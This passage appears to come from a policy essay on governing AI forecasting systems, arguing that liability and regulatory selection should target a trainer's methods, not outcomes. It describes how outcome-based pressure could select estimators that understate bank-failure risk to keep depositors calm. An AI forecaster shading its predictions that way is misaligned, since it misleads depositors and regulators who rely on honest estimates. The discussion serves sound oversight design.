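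Making the software company liable whenever its estimates lead to harm would work against separation, though it is a natural way to fill these gaps. If the company had to pay compensation each time a bank failed after the estimator forecast a high risk of failure, it would have a reason to train the estimator to give low forecasts. The law would then be a source of optimisation pressure. Doctors' prognoses would become less useful for the same reason if courts punished every gloomy one that came true.

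The trainer should therefore answer for its methods, meaning what data it used, how it scored and selected versions, and how honestly it tested the results. An auditor can check these without asking whether the bank survived. Responsibility for outcomes fits the Scaffold's author better, because choosing what to release already involves considering predicted consequences. Where a forecaster has great performative power, as a national forecasting office might, a public regulator should set the tie-breaking rule. Users should answer for the goals they pursue and the searches they run. The Scaffold's author should share that responsibility when it could see the misuse in its own records.

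Regulators need similar restraint. Suppose the banking regulator withdraws any estimator whose forecasts are followed by too many bank failures and approves those whose forecasts are followed by fewer. After several rounds, the surviving estimators will tend to be the ones that kept depositors calm, perhaps by understating risk. LawZero's rules forbid trainers from selecting Predictors this way, but a regulator outside the training process could still do it.

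The regulator can keep the estimator separate and still watch what happens to patients, as the lesson from medicine requires, if it uses outcomes to correct the rule for acting on forecasts and judges the estimator only by its fit to evidence. In the radiotherapy example, it would order the centre to resume treating fast-growing tumours and leave the survival model unchanged. The separation is harder to maintain when the estimator is at fault, for instance because it wrongly predicts how depositors react. The regulator would then learn of the fault from a bad outcome, and would have to confirm it on evidence that the forecast had not influenced before ordering a replacement.
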